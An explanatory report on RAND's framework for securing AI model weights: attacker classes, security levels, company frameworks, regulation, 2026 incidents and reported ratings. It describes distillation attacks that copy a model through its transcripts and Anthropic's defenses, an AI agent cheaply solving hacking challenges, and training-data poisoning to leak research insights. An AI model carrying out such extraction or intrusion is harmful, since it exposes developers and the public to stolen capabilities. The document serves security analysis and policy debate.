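The evidence on AI-assisted hacking comes from tests, and any new score based on them is an inference. In its 2026 study, RAND returned to hacking challenges it had given to people with access to AI chatbots. Those participants had almost never solved the harder ones, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. One AI agent, Claude Code, solved them all for less than $20 in total, using simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. RAND concluded that unskilled novices could exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they couldn't already. This is a reason to raise the OC1 scores for known flaws, which were 3 for flaws with a patch and 2 for those without a full one. It is weaker evidence about zero-days.

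The researchers also cite a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute on Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model. They say it suggests that AI may soon become too capable for tests on simulated, undefended networks. That would show growing skill at breaking into vulnerable systems, but a real company's security team might notice an attack and stop it.

Individual zero-days score 1 for OC1 and 2 for OC2. If AI agents can find unknown flaws as cheaply as Claude Code solved the challenges, both scores are too low, and a 2 or 3 for OC1 and a 3 or 4 for OC2 would be more plausible. The case for raising the scores for bulk access to zero-days is weaker, because bulk access requires a stock of flaws in widely used products, not just one. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws, and RAND cautions that tests of offense alone leave this out.

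Even a rise from 1 to 2 would change the list of defenses. If amateurs can find and exploit zero-days, defenses against zero-days belong at SL1 instead of SL2. If OC2 attackers can get zero-days in bulk, defenses against bulk zero-days move from SL3 to SL2. RAND introduced independent layers at SL3 partly to stop attackers with an occasional zero-day, so a company worried only about opportunists might then also need two layers.

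Distillation scores only 2 for OC3 and OC4, which may also be too low. In early 2025, OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had distilled its models. The accusation doesn't show how often distillation succeeds, and a distilled model may be much less capable than the original.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's strong results partly to techniques including distillation from reasoning models, but they don't say those models belonged to a competitor. A score of 3 for both classes may be more realistic than a 2, though this is an inference from thin evidence. A higher score wouldn't change the defenses' level, because they already start at SL3. It would make monitoring across accounts more urgent, since a limit on each account does little against someone with thousands of accounts.

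### Extending the framework to ideas

For their July 2026 report on algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 workshop experts, half of whom took part in person. Of the 44 attack vectors they list, they marked six as new:

- drawing information out of employees in conversation
- former employees who take knowledge with them
- looking over someone's shoulder
- surveillance from outside the premises
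- surveillance from inside the premises
- poisoning training data so that a model leaks insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the other 38 vectors as inherited from the 2024 catalog, which also had 38, but only about 30 of the original vectors appear in the new table. Distillation, password cracking and bulk access to zero-days are among those missing. Seduction and front operations are among the additions not marked as new.

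Ideas are harder to guard than weights mainly because they are small and widely shared. A company can keep its weights on a few servers and limit how much data leaves them. An important technique may fit into a few sentences, so the same limit would not protect it. It may also exist in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who works with it. Workshop participants pointed out that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

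The main defense is therefore compartmentalization, dividing up information so that few people know all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five "insight security levels" that add to the protections for weights. At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the benchmark includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. The experts disagreed about whether protection at the higher levels was worth the disruption. Some from traditional cybersecurity questioned the need for advanced physical measures such as shielded rooms, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential against states.

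## How AI companies and governments have used the report

Companies and governments have publicly used RAND's five security levels much more than its 38 attack vectors. The clearest reuse of the vectors is in RAND's own 2026 report on algorithmic insights, and none of the company frameworks described below goes through them one by one. A level is easier to cite because it fits into one line of a policy and implies a class of attacker, but a company can name a level without showing which attacks it has dealt with.

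Companies do work on individual vectors, such as distillation, without referring to the catalog. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report, describes how Anthropic defines and tests for distillation attacks. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the copied model gets noticeably better at high-risk tasks in coding, cyber offense or biology.

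Anthropic's defenses make each transcript less useful. Customers see only a summary of the model's reasoning, and a smaller model paraphrases much of the text the main model writes between uses of software tools. Anthropic tested the defenses by training other models on the altered transcripts. Those models' gains in coding and cyber offense were clearly smaller, but the results for biology were mixed. The company calls the defenses "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

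RAND's SL3 benchmark relies on query limits and monitoring instead, so Anthropic's approach is a useful addition to RAND's list.

### What the companies commit to

Most leading developers publish a safety framework that explains which capabilities they consider dangerous and how they will protect models that have them. The table compares five of these frameworks and lists the version of each.

| Developer and framework | RAND level named | Protection for the weights | Attackers left out |
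|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (2026) | SL4, alongside advice to the industry | The company's own "ASL-3" measures | Sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of zero-days |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | SL2, SL3 and SL4 | Recommended level rises with the model's capabilities | None by name, but SL2 and SL3 aren't meant to stop capable states |
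| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | None | A "High" standard, described by types of control | None by name |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | None | Restricted access and protection against hacking | None by name |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | None | Enough to stop a motivated non-state actor | States, by implication |

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale most directly. It recommends security "generally aligned" with SL2 for models that could give significant help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. The recommendation rises to SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and to SL4 for models that could fully automate a research team's work. SL2 is a low bar for a model that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, because RAND intends it to stop only opportunistic attackers, not criminal syndicates or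 insiders. Google also recommends these levels for the whole field, arguing that one company's security achieves much less if its competitors' models are easy to steal.

Anthropic has its own scale, with names that are easy to confuse with RAND's. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it was adopting the ASL-3 standard with the release of Claude Opus 4, partly to protect the weights from theft. ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 aim to stop similar outside attackers, including criminal groups, but they differ on insiders. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, although RAND assumes these insiders have little money or hacking skill. ASL-3 excludes "sophisticated" insiders, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

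Version 3 of Anthropic's policy seems to have narrowed this difference without removing it. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that security must now cover insider threats, and that Anthropic recommends the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive. He welcomed the reference to RAND's SL4. But Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still put sophisticated insiders out of scope, so the company was recommending more security to the industry than it claimed to have achieved itself.

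The other three frameworks are harder to compare with RAND's levels. xAI names a type of attacker, but "motivated non-state actor" could mean anyone from an amateur with $1,000 to a syndicate with $1 million. OpenAI lists security controls, such as access management and defense in depth, without saying which attackers they should stop. Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". This qualification matters most at the higher levels, where the measures are expensive and interfere with ordinary work.

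### Laws, codes and official guidance

The European Union came closest to writing a RAND security level into its rules. The third draft of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in March 2025, called for developers of the riskiest models to meet at least RAND's security level 3 (SL3) or an equivalent. The final version, published in July 2025, instead has each developer set its own "security goal" and specify which attackers it covers. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders.

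This is close to SL3 in substance, but it removes the common standard, so two developers could both follow the code while preparing for criminal groups of very different ability. The final wording does have an advantage over a bare level because each developer has to name the attackers it is preparing for.

The code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these provisions. The EU's AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign the code. It requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure, but it doesn't use RAND's report to define "adequate".

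California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is also binding. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft and tampering by people inside or outside the company. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a company that openly prepares only for criminals can comply.

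President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which predates the RAND catalog, required developers of the largest models to tell the government how they protected their weights. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on security agencies to work with developers against hackers and insiders, but it imposed no duty on companies.

The United Kingdom has relied on voluntary measures. Its 2025 code of practice for the cyber security of AI sets out 13 principles that cover AI systems from design to disposal. The principles apply to AI systems in general and don't set a level of protection for frontier weights. At the May 2024 Seoul summit, co-hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies promised to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect unreleased weights, but they didn't specify a level of protection either.

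The firmest official use of RAND's security levels was in a draft that the EU later changed. The binding rules in Europe and California require security or disclosure in general terms, so a regulator who wanted to use RAND's scale would have to argue that it shows what "adequate" means.

### Thefts since the report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only modestly reassuring, because state operations often go undetected and a company that discovers a theft may have reasons to keep it quiet.

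The incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involved access to its models rather than theft of their weights. In April, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks, but nobody took weights or customer data. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

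In RAND's terms, the contractors combined a supplier's weakness with a stolen credential. The protections around the weights may have worked well, but the incident didn't test them, since nobody is known to have tried to take the weights. It does show a weakness in detection, because the quick response began only after someone outside the company noticed.

Attempts to copy models through their answers have been more visible. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic had accused Chinese competitors of trying to extract Claude's capabilities (Vicens and Baptista, 2026, *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One case of illicit distillation was the only misuse in that report to involve Anthropic's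 most capable model families, Fable and Mythos.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic says in its risk report that better defenses against distillation may make stealing model weights more attractive. As the company checks customers' identities more carefully and makes transcripts less useful to copy, the weights become a better target by comparison. Defenders who use the RAND catalog should therefore expect attackers to switch vectors, and a drop in one kind of attack may not mean that the overall threat has fallen.

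### The December 2026 ratings

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* carries an account by Reuters, which could not independently verify the story.

The fullest summary is *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

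The objection matters for the exact rating. An outsider can learn a lot from public documents, interviews and past incidents, but can't test whether two layers of defense would fail independently, and SL3 requires that test. Without access, RAND could have missed a gap or a strong protection that Anthropic keeps secret. The difference between SL3 and a level slightly below it is probably too fine to judge from outside.

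The objection matters much less for the main conclusion, because Anthropic had already reached it. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said in its August risk report that its ASL-3 protections cover attacks by criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not by sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of zero-days. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, can stop those last two. Faisal notes that the company also says it is investing heavily to be able to stop them.

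OpenAI's position is less clear because the accounts of the story include no comparable statement from the company. The reported rating agrees with an earlier estimate for the industry. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, described frontier companies' security as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. That estimate isn't a separate test of either company, and it may draw on much of the same public information.

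Anyone who hears that a company has reached a RAND level should ask who assessed it, what they could see, which attackers they considered and which measures were missing. For Anthropic, the reported rating and the company's own report give different answers:

| Question | Rating reported in December | Anthropic's August report |
|---|---|---|
| Who assessed the company? | RAND, according to Anthropic | Anthropic |
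| With what access? | None to internal systems, according to Anthropic | Full internal access |
| Against which attackers? | RAND's classes; SL3 is for criminal syndicates and insiders | Criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies |
| Which measures are missing? | Not given in the published accounts | Ten controls listed, with caveats on six removed |

The last row limits what a reader can conclude from either source. The ten controls include limits on how much data can leave the system, two-person approval for access to the weights, a list of permitted programs, hardware security keys and hourly logins for privileged accounts. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but redacted the caveats, and the public version doesn't show which controls they apply to.

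The redactions are reasonable, since a list of weak points would help an attacker. Still, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights, a control that covers most copies is much weaker than one that covers all of them.

The ten controls also concentrate on digital attacks. They address stolen credentials, unauthorized code and the movement of data, and two-person approval makes it harder for one insider to act alone. None of them deals directly with physical break-ins, equipment tampered with before delivery, or signals that leak from hardware. Anthropic may have other measures against these threats, so this list alone is not enough to check a claim of SL3 or SL4 against the catalog.

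The evaluation organization METR was more open about its access when it reviewed a different part of Anthropic's August report, the section on misalignment, which is the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state at the start that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could veto or redact their review but redacted nothing. This lets readers decide how much weight to give the findings, and a similar statement would make the December ratings far more useful.

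### Should states require protection against states?

Warnings about weak security at AI companies date from around the time the catalog was published. In June 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, had met with insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies and concluded that some of the labs had very poor defenses against espionage. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team said the problem could be solved but would "take some work".

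Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser whom RAND interviewed for its 2024 report, sees a mismatch between how companies describe the risks of AI and how much they spend on cybersecurity. She thinks they could do much more on security and that the government should require it.

There is a strong economic argument for requiring developers to protect their model weights. If someone steals a model and uses it in an attack, much of the harm falls on people who have no connection with the developer, so the developer has too little reason to pay for protection. Competition makes this worse, because a company that isolates its weights slows its own researchers but not its rivals'. A rule for everyone would remove most of that disadvantage, at least among companies in the same country.

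Some of the measures RAND recommends for the higher security levels take years to put in place, so a government that waits for a confirmed theft would start too late to protect the models that companies build in the meantime.

One argument against a requirement is the cost. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli account of the *Financial Times* story, warns that stronger security could be very expensive for the companies. Salaries are probably the smaller part of that expense. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for a security team of about 100, which would cost $50 million a year at a hypothetical $500,000 per person. That is less than the $78 million RAND cited for training GPT-4 alone.

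The larger drawback is likely to be slower service and research, including safety research, because SL4 restricts access to the weights and limits what data can leave the system.

It is also unclear what a company would have to do to comply, since RAND's experts couldn't agree on what would stop the best state operations. On the same day as the ratings, the *New York Times* reported that hackers with suspected ties to China had broken into sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. The *Jerusalem Post* notes that Reuters could not verify that report either. If it is accurate, even organizations that specialize in secrecy can fail to stop a determined state, and a law requiring AI companies to succeed would require something nobody knows how to guarantee.

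Copying the benchmarks into law wouldn't solve this problem, and RAND says they aren't a compliance standard. Under a fixed checklist, a company could be penalized for using a better alternative, or could pass while neglecting a copy of the weights stored somewhere else.

Openly available models also weaken the case for a requirement, though how much depends on how good they are. According to a post on ai.rud.is, GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, is as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. If so, an attacker would gain little by stealing Mythos 5. But the post gives this as an opinion and doesn't compare the two models. If open models lag by even a few months, an attacker would still gain a real advantage from theft.

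These objections are stronger against a legal duty to reach SL4 or SL5 than against a duty to undergo independent testing. A government could require companies to name the attackers they prepare for and give outside assessors inside access to check the defenses. The assessors could see the caveats that a public report has to leave out, and publish the result without the details. On the day of the *Financial Times* story, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for independent evaluators to get access to developers' internal systems to assess capabilities and safety measures. If they could also check how the weights are protected, that would answer Anthropic's objection to RAND's ratings.
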